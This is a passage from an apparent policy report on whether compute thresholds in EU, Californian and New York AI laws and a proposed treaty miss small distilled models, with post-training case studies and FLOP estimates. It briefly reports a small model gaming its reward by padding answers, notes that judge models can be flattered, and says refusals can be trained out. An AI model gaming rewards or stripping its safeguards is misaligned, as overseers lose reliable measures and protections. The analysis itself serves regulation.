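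Even when the base model's training compute is counted, a small model can fall well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, one-sixteenth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, its developer would have to train it on nearly 240 trillion tokens. The largest token count among the Commission's examples of models with around a billion parameters is 36 trillion.

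The state laws use a shorter definition, which counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Cooley points out that post-training could therefore push a model over 10^26 operations even if the original run fell short. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or the training of a teacher model.

All these totals come from the developers. In November 2026 three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on self-declarations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check compute claims.

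### When someone else changes the model

Most small specialised models start as another company's open-weight model, so the law also has to define when the second developer takes on duties of its own. In principle, the European Commission's test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, it applies a compute threshold, under which the second developer becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the developer can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

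For the 7-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The post-training run on a billion tokens uses one five-thousandth of that, so the developer of the specialised version would have no obligations under these rules. The original provider's duties would still apply to the model it released. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it mainly forward-looking.

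The one-third rule assumes that a change in a model grows with the compute spent on it. This is reasonable for general ability but doubtful for a single skill, since a short training run on well-chosen data can change one skill a great deal while leaving the rest roughly as they were. The European Commission's broader test of significant change would leave room to treat such a run as an exception, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually. But in its FAQ, the Commission tells developers that they become providers specifically when they pass the one-third threshold, and most will surely rely on that.

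### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature had tried to deal with distillation directly. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the state's original definition of a frontier model covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models with similar capabilities that a developer had distilled from one of those models, if the smaller model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

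This was the only provision in the three laws based on where a small model's ability came from. The March 2026 amendments deleted it, along with the $100 million cost test, and kept the simple threshold of 10^26 operations that California uses.

The deletion reduced coverage less than it may seem. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 per cent of peak speed, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The billion-token run would cost about $60. The original law also applied only to large developers, defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute. The clause would therefore have covered a leading company's cheaper, distilled version of its own flagship model. It would not have covered a graduate student or a criminal group distilling the same model, because they would have spent too little on the run and would not have counted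 as large developers.

A clause with no minimum cost would formally have covered them, but it would also have covered thousands of harmless models, because developers now routinely train on the outputs of stronger ones. The state would have had no easy way of knowing who had done so.

### A ban with a cap on clusters

Scher and colleagues' treaty is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from an international authority, which would monitor them and allow only listed techniques. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training and would be banned above 10^23 FLOP. Several well-known open-weight models are just over the 10^24 limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

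A limit on total training compute can't be enforced if nobody can see the training, so the treaty also limits computing speed. Outside monitored facilities, no one could keep a cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have a combined TPP of 253,184, about one forty-seventh of the threshold in the US rule of November 2026.

Scher and colleagues argue that the cap would make an illegally large run infeasibly slow. That seems right for the main limit, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would reach 10^23, the limit for post-training, in six months and 10^22, the lowest limit, in 18 days. A group willing to wait six months could therefore break either of the lower limits on hardware that the treaty lets it keep privately.

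The small developer wouldn't need to break any rules, because its eight H100s are half the cap and its training run is far below the monitoring threshold. This is partly deliberate, since the treaty is meant to stop superintelligence while leaving room for safe, application-specific AI. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise a fixed compute limit would allow more capable models every year. The paper describes the treaty's limits as best guesses, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

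### Reaching below the line

The AI Act is the only one of the three laws that lets officials single out a model below the compute threshold. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria listed by the Commission include capability evaluation results, the number of users, and the model's access to tools. Once notified, the provider has the same duties as if the model had passed 10^25 FLOP, and it must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment.

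This power addresses part of the challenge from small models. If somebody trained a general model with 10^24 FLOP that performed as well as frontier models, the Commission could cover it without changing the law. A specialised model would be harder to cover, because the power applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act doesn't settle whether a model that matches the frontier at one dangerous task has "equivalent" capabilities overall. The duties also fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and someone building a weapon in private has no reason to do that.

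Designation also requires the Commission to know that the model exists. Providers must notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but to find models below that threshold, officials depend on their own monitoring, outside researchers and the panel.

California has a slower way to correct its threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend updates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* contrasts this with New York, where the Department of Financial Services can make rules itself, including additional reporting requirements. If California's department found that the 10^26 threshold excluded dangerous models, only the legislature could change it, and the change would apply to every developer at once.

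### The first-filter defence

Defenders of compute thresholds mainly reply that they intend a threshold as a simple first filter, not a measure of risk. Officials then need to scrutinise closely only the handful of models it picks out. The Commission reasons similarly about its lower threshold. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable approach at present because the many companies that must check whether they are covered need a test that is easy to apply.

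The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which an expert group published in June 2025 at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, reached a similar view. It judged training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but advised combining it with other measures for most regulatory purposes. SB 53 combines it with revenue, but revenue only indicates which developers can afford the duties, so compute is still the law's only measure for identifying risky models.

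The reply answers the complaint that FLOP don't measure danger, because a first filter doesn't have to. Evaluating every model on the internet would cost far more than any regulator has, and most of those models are harmless. But it implies that falling below the threshold is no evidence that a model is safe. It also depends on a later evaluation to correct the filter's mistakes, and only models above the threshold reach that stage. If a harmless model is included, its provider can contest the result or the evaluation will find nothing, with some work wasted, but a dangerous model below the threshold isn't evaluated.

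How much this matters depends on where the danger lies. If it comes mainly from broad abilities that appear first in the largest models, a compute threshold will miss little of it, at least for a time. If some of it comes from narrow skills that models can learn with little compute, the threshold will consistently miss that part, and lowering it enough to catch those models would cover too many others for it to be a useful filter. In the EU, designation could cover a few of the missed models. California and New York have no equivalent, and both define catastrophic risk as harm involving a frontier model, so if a small model gave expert help with a biological weapon, its developer would have had nothing to report under either law.

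## How a small model is trained to match a large one on a single task

Developers of small specialised models do nearly all their work in post-training, using a modest amount of computing to train an existing model thoroughly on one kind of task. The Chinese social media company Sina Weibo has published how it trained two such models, VibeThinker-1.5B and VibeThinker-3B, which have 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller model, and *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger.

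### The base model and the task data

The developer starts from an open-weight model, called the base model. It should be small and have been trained on plenty of relevant material, but it can be bad at the task itself. VibeThinker-1.5B began as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba released in September 2024 after training it mostly on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 4.3 per cent on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. After post-training, VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74.4 per cent.

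Next the developer needs thousands of problems with reliable answers. The VibeThinker-3B team began with maths problems whose answers it trusted and programming problems with working tests. It rewrote these into new problems by combining concepts or changing constraints. The new problems had no answer key, so strong teacher models solved each one several times, and the team took the most common answer as correct. It then threw out garbled questions, repetitive solutions, wrong final answers, programs that failed their tests, and anything that shared long runs of words with the benchmarks it planned to use.

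### Learning from worked answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict worked solutions token by token, just as it learned to predict ordinary text in pre-training. The solutions come from the teachers, so this step is a form of distillation. The VibeThinker-3B team kept several different solutions to each problem instead of only the best one. They trained the model for five passes over the whole collection, then two more over a harder subset. This subset contained only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens, to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

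The team also used an unusual test to choose among copies of the model saved during training. It measured how often each copy solved a problem at least once in several attempts. For each field, the team picked the copy that found the most valid solutions, then merged the parameters of the chosen copies into one model. Reinforcement learning can do little with a problem that the model never solves. If the model is right once in eight attempts, it is not much use yet, but reinforcement learning can make its correct answers more frequent.

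### Reinforcement learning

In this step the model practises. It attempts each problem several times, a program marks every attempt 1 or 0, and the training software adjusts the parameters so that the successful attempts become more likely. Both VibeThinker models use a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

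If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

VibeThinker's variant multiplies the advantage by a weight that is highest when half the attempts at a problem succeed, so training favours problems the model can solve but not reliably. If p is the share of right answers, the weight is exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5) and λ sets how strongly the method favours such problems. With λ at 1, a problem the model solves four times out of eight has a weight of 1, and one it solves seven times out of eight has 0.73.

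VibeThinker-3B was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, then programming, then science questions. The mathematics stage ended with a round that rewarded short correct solutions slightly more than long ones. The team then collected correct solutions from the versions saved after each subject and fine-tuned a single model on them, favouring solutions to which that model still assigned a low probability. A last round of reinforcement learning trained it to follow users' instructions.

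Reinforcement learning can improve even a very small model without showing it a teacher's solutions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) applies it to a model with 0.8 billion parameters that answers questions with a search tool. Training on a single machine with four chips raised the share of exactly right answers, averaged over seven benchmarks, from 9 per cent to about 30 per cent.

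### Why the checking has to be automatic

This recipe depends on a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones, first to filter the teachers' solutions and then to supply the reward. Training produces too many answers for people to mark. DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 2025, learned competition mathematics from only about 40,000 problems, but the batch sizes on its model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, add up to about two million attempted solutions in the first 1,520 training steps.

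A second AI model could do the marking, but it would be slower and would make mistakes. For these reasons, Luo, Tan and colleagues, who built DeepScaleR, removed every problem that only a language model could grade. A model in training can also learn to get high marks from a judge model without getting better at the task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns reasoning in Greek, points out that a reward made of fixed rules cannot drift or respond to flattery, and that people can audit it line by line. Fixed rules can still be wrong. One of the project's scoring programs misread Greek numbers, in which 17.500 means 17,500.

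Developers also have to reward the behaviour they want. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small model had to cite a set of features that was sufficient and included no unnecessary ones, and an exact program checked its answers. The first reward gave more weight to including enough features than to leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 training steps, the model had learned to pad its answers. The share with no unnecessary features had fallen from 58 to 33 per cent, while the reward had risen slightly.

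The small search model also did worst when it was rewarded only for exactly right answers, even when scored on how many answers it got exactly right. Partial credit worked better, perhaps because a weak model rarely gets an answer completely right and has few successes to learn from without it. A small developer therefore needs a checker and some skill in designing rewards, but once it has both, practice requires little more than chip time.

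### More computing for each answer

The last step is to add test-time compute. VibeThinker-3B can attempt a problem 32 times, pick out five key claims from each attempt, and try to refute them. Each attempt's reliability score is the share of its claims that were not refuted, raised to the fifth power, so a single refuted claim lowers the score from 1 to 0.33. The model then chooses the answer with the highest total score across attempts. This raised its AIME 2026 score from 94.3 to 97.1 per cent, but used more than 32 times the computing per question.

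A model does not have to judge its own output when a real checker is available. Tsou and Wu (2026), in *Correct First, Fast Second*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write programs for a V100 and ran each one to see whether it worked. In their step-by-step system, taking the best of eight attempts instead of one raised the share of correct programs from 3 to 33 per cent. Simply asking the same model for a program gave 30 per cent, so the gain is smaller than it looks. But only the step-by-step system solved any of the ten tasks that required fusing several operations into one program, and it solved three.

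### VibeThinker-3B against larger models

VibeThinker-3B came out in June 2026. The table compares it with five much larger models on AIME 2026, LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 doctoral-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry). Scores are percentages and exclude the extra attempts.

| Model | Released | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA-Diamond |
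|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | undisclosed | 95.1 | 84.8 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | undisclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

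In mathematics the small model is level with the others, though AIME is now too easy for all of them to show much difference. On IMO-AnswerBench, which has 400 olympiad-level problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4 per cent, against 78.3 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 83.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. In programming it comes close to them on LiveCodeBench, but on OJBench, a harder set of contest problems, it scored 38.6, ten points behind DeepSeek V3.2 and twenty behind Gemini 3 Pro.

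To test the model on new problems, the team entered it in eight contests that the programming site LeetCode held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model made four attempts at each of 32 problems and passed all the hidden tests in 123 of the 128 attempts. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, passed in 122. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in 127 and GPT-5.3-Codex in all 128, and both are from February 2026.

The models VibeThinker-3B matched were four to seven months old. The comparison does not include Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. Premise 1 of the challenge concerns frontier models of the same date, so VibeThinker-3B supports a slightly weaker claim, that a small model catches up on some tasks within about half a year.

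Raschka adds in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the rival models' scores come from their makers' reports and public leaderboards rather than from one shared test. VibeThinker-3B's developers also didn't measure what each step of the recipe contributes, so nobody can say which steps others could skip when copying it. Raschka also notes that the model wasn't trained to use tools or work through longer programming jobs. In an online discussion, *I tested this model*, one user complained that it was far worse than a general model of similar size at turning research papers into code. The developers called the criticism fair and replied that they had concentrated on contest-style problems.

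### Why some tasks suit small models

VibeThinker-3B trails all five larger models on GPQA-Diamond, by 12 to 22 points. Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They suggest that reasoning with checkable answers reuses a few procedures, such as searching, testing constraints, correcting errors and combining steps, which a small number of parameters can hold. Broad knowledge consists of many separate facts, each of which takes up parameters.

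GPQA-Diamond is weak evidence for this, because other small models score higher than VibeThinker-3B. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2 per cent, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion parameters, scores 81.9, about the same as DeepSeek V3.2 with 671 billion. VibeThinker's score rose from 46.7 to 70.2 between its two versions, a much larger gain than doubling its size would suggest. Scores evidently depend on reasoning and good training as well as stored facts, so part of VibeThinker-3B's deficit probably comes from its base model and its focus on mathematics and code.

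Studies of factual recall support the hypothesis better. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot retrieve. Going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts not stored from 85 to 23 per cent. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent. They still failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts when answering directly, but only 11 or 12 per cent when they could reason first. Reasoning therefore helps a model retrieve facts it has stored, but a small model has stored far fewer of them.

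*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds that models of a given size have not become better at storing facts over time, although ever smaller models have become able to reason. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 3 family, moving up to 27 billion parameters improved knowledge greatly but reasoning only modestly. The paper presents this as a description of the models tested, not a general law, and reasoning gains varied considerably between families.

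A small model is therefore most likely to match a large one on a task that needs few stored facts and has answers a program can check. A developer can partly make up for missing facts by giving the model a search tool, as with the 0.8-billion-parameter model above.

Sorting and labelling text is another task of this kind, because the text itself contains the facts the model needs. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to identify relations in text, such as who works for whom. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.83, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in early 2026. The two large models got only a short instruction and no examples. RoBERTa, an older kind of model that only classifies text, also beat both after training on the task, so the advantage came from this training, which the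 large models had not received.

### Little Dragon

The same question applies to a more striking result from October 2026. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes Little Dragon, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication on an AI chip. A kernel can run many times faster if it splits its loops into blocks of the right size, keeps data in fast memory and divides the work well among the chip's processing units. These choices interact, so compilers (software that turns code into machine instructions) usually try thousands of combinations to find a good one. Little Dragon instead writes a complete optimisation script in one go.

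Tang and colleagues built the training data by running TVM MetaSchedule, an open-source search tool, on 54,116 different computations and keeping the fastest scripts that passed their checks. From these they made about 60,000 examples of writing a script from scratch and 48,000 of improving an existing one. A teacher model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3, wrote only the explanations attached to the scripts. The base model was ByteDance's Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct.

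In reinforcement learning, a program ran each script on an H100 and gave a reward in stages:

- 0 if the output was unreadable
- 0.05 to 0.15 if it was readable but did not yield a program that compiled
- 0.35 if the kernel compiled but gave wrong results
- 1 if the results were right, plus a bonus for speed

The steps gave the model credit for partial progress. Only correct kernels could earn the speed bonus, so the model gained nothing by making an incorrect kernel fast.

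The test used 116 new kernels to optimise from scratch and 194 requests to improve an existing script, with eight outputs for each. The table gives the percentage of all outputs that were correct and the percentage that were also much faster than the starting point.

| Model | Date | From scratch: correct | From scratch: over 10 times faster | Improving: correct | Improving: at least twice as fast |
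|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Dragon | October 2026 | 91.27 | 77.69 | 92.01 | 59.28 |
| Little Dragon before reinforcement learning | October 2026 | 89.33 | 64.98 | 91.95 | 37.24 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 64.01 | 36.96 | 45.81 | 14.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.38 | 6.03 | 45.55 | 17.33 |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct (base model) | 2025 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.12 | 1.22 |

Among first outputs that were correct, Little Dragon's median speedup was 71.8 times when writing from scratch and 2.74 times when improving a script. The corresponding medians were 11.2 and 1.26 times for Opus 5, and 24.0 and 1.61 times for GPT-6 Astra. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for almost all of the correctness, and reinforcement learning mainly made the kernels faster.

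The speedups are large partly because they are measured against the compiler's default settings, which are slow. On one matrix multiplication, Little Dragon achieved a 585-fold speedup, but the ordinary search had already achieved 374-fold. The model mainly saves time, finding a good script in about one thirty-ninth of the time the search needed. The correctness check was also light, using a single random test input for each computation.

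### Is an untrained rival a fair one?

Little Dragon was trained on more than 100,000 examples of this exact task, while the rival models were trained on none. The rivals also had to work in unfamiliar languages. When starting from scratch, they wrote whole kernels in TVM's own programming language, while Little Dragon wrote scripts in a compact notation made for it. When improving a script, the rivals had to use Little Dragon's notation.

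TVM's language had also just changed. *Align documentation with tirx/s_tir namespace split* (Hong, 2026) recorded in March 2026 that the project had split an old set of commands in two and renamed them. The example inputs for Little Dragon use the new names, which models trained mostly on older code could easily get wrong. This might explain why GPT-6 Astra was correct only 9 per cent of the time from scratch, yet produced a higher median speedup than Opus 5 when it was correct. Its difficulty seems to have been with the language rather than with making kernels fast, though Tang and colleagues did not test this.

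The rivals also had no chance to run their code and correct it, which is how programmers normally use such models. *PTXBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave general models 20,000 to 30,000 tokens of documentation and let them revise their H100 kernels over eight rounds, with error messages and timings after each. On a demanding kernel used in training language models, Claude Opus 4.8 was correct in 50 per cent of first rounds and in 90 per cent of all rounds together. The tasks differed from Little Dragon's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a single attempt without feedback understates what a frontier model can do. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), AI agents that wrote and tested their own code produced a kernel 1.71 times as fast as one from an expert-written library, which is a much harder standard to beat than a compiler's default settings.

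Specialised training doesn't always work this well. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times the size of Little Dragon, on corrected versions of its own failed kernels. The model improved on several tasks, but the improvement carried over unevenly to new ones.

The Little Dragon comparison is therefore an unfair measure of which model is more capable. With the same training, or just with documentation and several tries, Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra would surely have closed much of the gap. The result is consistent with the view that more training compute makes a better general model. But a regulator is more practically concerned with what somebody with a small budget can build, and for that purpose it matters little why the frontier models did badly. Little Dragon writes a correct script nine times out of ten, and it would be just as useful to its owner if Opus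 5 did too.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Developers usually report training in chip-hours. Multiplying these by 3,600 seconds and by the chip's peak speed gives the largest number of FLOP the run can have used. Xu and colleagues put the post-training of VibeThinker-1.5B at about 3,900 hours on H800s, which cost less than $8,000 at $2 an hour:

3,900 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This total, which assumes the chips run at peak speed, is about 700 times below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The true figure is lower, because no training run reaches peak speed and reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which chips do less efficiently. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the total would be 5.6 × 10^21 operations, below the 10^22 at which the draft treaty would begin to monitor training.

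The 758 H100-class chips that fit under the US threshold of November 2026 could deliver 3,900 chip-hours in about five hours. Eight of them would need 20 days. Xu and colleagues report that the post-training of DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 H800-hours. VibeThinker-1.5B beat that 671-billion-parameter model, released in January 2025, by 74.4 to 70.0 per cent on AIME 2025. Sina Weibo has not published the hours for VibeThinker-3B, but even with ten times as many as its predecessor, its training compute would be about 70 times below 10^25 operations.

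Older chips have been enough for this kind of work since at least 2025. DeepScaleR's developers trained it on 8 A100s at first and 32 later. The training took 3,800 GPU-hours in total and cost about $4,500. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations per second, that is at most 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The model scored 43.1 per cent on AIME 2024, slightly above the 40.0 per cent of OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024.

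Luo and colleagues reduced the computing needed by limiting the model to short solutions at first and by starting from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. They estimate that copying DeepSeek's method directly would have taken at least 70,000 A100-hours, even for a model this small. That is about 8 × 10^22 FLOP at peak speed, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. All these totals cover only post-training and exclude the computing used to train the base models and teachers.

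## How much of a small model's ability comes from larger models

VibeThinker-3B and Little Dragon both began as other companies' models and learned partly from larger ones. Defenders of compute rules can therefore argue that rules on large models still affect small ones indirectly. Whether they do depends on which of the earlier models were large enough to fall under a rule, and on whether anyone can still withhold them.

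### A ledger for two small models

VibeThinker-3B is built on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which Alibaba trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, according to *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024). At six FLOP per parameter per token, that took about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. But Alibaba had started from a general model, Qwen2.5, and *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) puts that model's pre-training data at 18 trillion tokens. If the 3-billion-parameter version was trained on all of them, that adds 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Little Dragon's base has 8.2 billion parameters and was trained on 6 trillion tokens, according to *Seed-Coder* (2025), which took about 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

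Tang and colleagues do not publish chip-hours for Little Dragon's own training, but their example counts allow a guess at the computation involved. They fine-tuned the model on two passes through about 106,000 examples, then had it make eight attempts at each of about 60,800 prompts. If every example and attempt was 10,000 tokens long, including the prompt, the two stages would have taken about 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

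| Training compute (FLOP) | VibeThinker-3B | Little Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Unpublished; at most 1.4 × 10^22 for its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor | Unpublished; perhaps 4 × 10^20 |
| Base model's pre-training | 4.2 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| Teacher's training | Unknown, because the teachers are unnamed | Kimi K3, probably above 10^25 |

Even if the guess for Little Dragon's post-training is ten times too low, the base would still have taken 70 times as much computing as the post-training. For VibeThinker-1.5B, whose developers did publish their chip-hours, the same method gives about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP for the base, at least twelve times the post-training. The well-known figure of under $8,000 spent on post-training therefore covers less than a tenth of the computing behind that model.

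The objection is right that the headline costs leave out most of the computing. But this is of limited help to a regulator, because both base models are also below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, by factors of about 24 and 34. They exceed only the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which carries lighter duties.

The teacher, however, very probably crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, and only the active ones count in the formula. At that size, training passes 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens for *Kimi K2* (2025) and added about 15 trillion more for *Kimi K2.5* (2026), so K3 very probably used more than 16 trillion.

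The earlier models K2 and K2.5 were below the threshold. K2, with 32 billion active parameters, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and K2.5 took about 6 × 10^24. VibeThinker-3B matched several large models on competition mathematics, including K2.5, so a teacher model at least as good as VibeThinker-3B at that task was available below the threshold.

Published comparisons often openly leave out inherited compute. In a chart of small models, *Limite 1B* (2026) counts only the Coder stage's compute for VibeThinker-3B, which omits about three-quarters of its base model's total. The chart also leaves reinforcement learning out of the figure for Limite 1B itself. A note explains both choices, but readers who look only at the plotted points will compare figures that cover different parts of training.

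The omission can also matter legally. *Thomson* (2026), on continuing the training of frontier models, reports 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger model and concludes that this is well below 10^25. That total corresponds to 88,000 hours on B200s, so it measures the training that the developer ran itself. If the starting parameters came from another company, the European Commission's method would add the computing used to produce them, and starting from a model like K3 could bring the total above 10^25.

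### One teacher, many students

Counting a teacher model's training compute towards a student's total raises the problem of how to divide that compute among students, since one teacher can have many. Kimi K2.5 generated early post-training data for Inkling, a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent.

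One could count the full 6 × 10^24 FLOP towards every student. The totals would then add up to far more computing than anyone ever performed, and every student of K3, however harmless, would exceed 10^25. Dividing the FLOP equally among the students avoids double counting, but with a thousand students each share would be only 6 × 10^21, and it would shrink whenever somebody trained another. Nobody could calculate each share anyway, because people who download a model need not tell anyone what they do with it.

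The remaining option is to count only the compute used to generate the outputs that the student learned from, which is roughly what the Commission does. For Little Dragon, this is almost nothing. If K3 wrote a thousand tokens of explanation for each of the 108,594 examples, generating them took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

Counting all of the teacher's training toward the student is right when asking whether a control on large training runs could have prevented the student, since all of that training had to happen first. When asking what the next developer must spend, only the teacher's outputs matter, and the base model is free. Dividing the teacher's training equally answers neither question.

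There is also no natural point at which to stop counting other models' contributions. Alibaba used an older coding model to write part of the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder. For Seed-Coder, ByteDance had DeepSeek-V2-Chat grade 222,066 code files, trained a small model to predict the grades, and used that model to discard the worst tenth of its code from GitHub. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine teacher models, all built in-house, that Moonshot distilled into K3.

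### What the teachers supplied

A large teacher model's compute is a poor measure of how much it taught a smaller one. Little Dragon is the clearer case, because a compiler's search produced its scripts and K3 only explained them. A checker compared each explanation with the facts. In fine-tuning, each explanation token had half the weight of an ordinary script token and a quarter of the weight of a token for the numerical choices that determine a kernel's speed.

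K3 could hardly have taught Little Dragon the skill itself. When asked to improve existing scripts, K3 was correct 38 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for Little Dragon before any reinforcement learning, and under 5 per cent of K3's outputs made a script at least twice as fast. K3 had no training in the notation, so these figures understate its ability, but they do show that Little Dragon was not copying K3's answers.

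Reinforcement learning then improved the student further without a teacher. The version trained with reinforcement learning produced a faster kernel than the version without it on 145 of the 170 improvement prompts where both gave a correct, timed first answer. In some cases it also beat the compiler search that had supplied its examples. On one softmax computation, it reached a 70-fold speedup, compared with 22-fold for the search.

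The search took between 29 and 171 minutes on three of the test computations. Even at 29 minutes each, the 54,116 searches behind the training data would have taken about 26,000 hours of machine time. Much of that time goes on compiling and timing programs, and none of it is AI training, so a rule on large models would not affect this source of training data.

VibeThinker-3B depends much more on its teachers, which supplied its worked solutions and some of its answer keys. But where Xu and colleagues could check solutions automatically, using a weaker teacher would mainly mean generating more attempts, because the filter discards the failed ones. K2 uses less than a third of K3's active parameters, so three attempts by K2 take about as much computing as one by K3.

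This substitution fails on problems the weaker teacher never solves. Those problems may be the valuable ones, since the second round of fine-tuning focused on hard problems. The later stages didn't need solutions from a teacher, but the last stage, which trained the model to follow instructions, used other models to judge open-ended answers.

### Holding back a teacher

A rule that kept strong teacher models from the public would delay the small models that need to learn from them. Existing AI model laws do not prevent public release, since a developer can meet every requirement and still publish the weights. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, a commentary written just after K3 appeared, doubts that Moonshot will comply with California's or the EU's rules in practice and expects neither government to act for now.

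The delay ends once the weights are public, at least for any ability that smaller models can learn from that model. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights before the end of the month. By October, Tang and colleagues had used it for Little Dragon. A small developer also doesn't need the hardware to run such a large model. Open weights let hosting companies run it on their own hardware, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains.

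The price is also low. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, according to Fortune, so a thousand tokens of explanation for every Little Dragon example would cost about $1,600. A billion tokens of worked solutions would cost $15,000 from K3, or $870 from DeepSeek V4. Later rules cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, and a developer who needs answers that a downloaded model refuses to give can train it to stop refusing.

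Controls could still limit access to a stronger teacher model. If K3 remained the best open model for two years, developers could keep improving their students with better practice and checkers, but they would have no public source of worked answers to problems K3 can't solve. This benefit counts in favour of rules for large models, but it lasts only as long as every developer with a stronger model keeps that model closed, including developers outside the reach of European and American law.

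### What closed developers can limit

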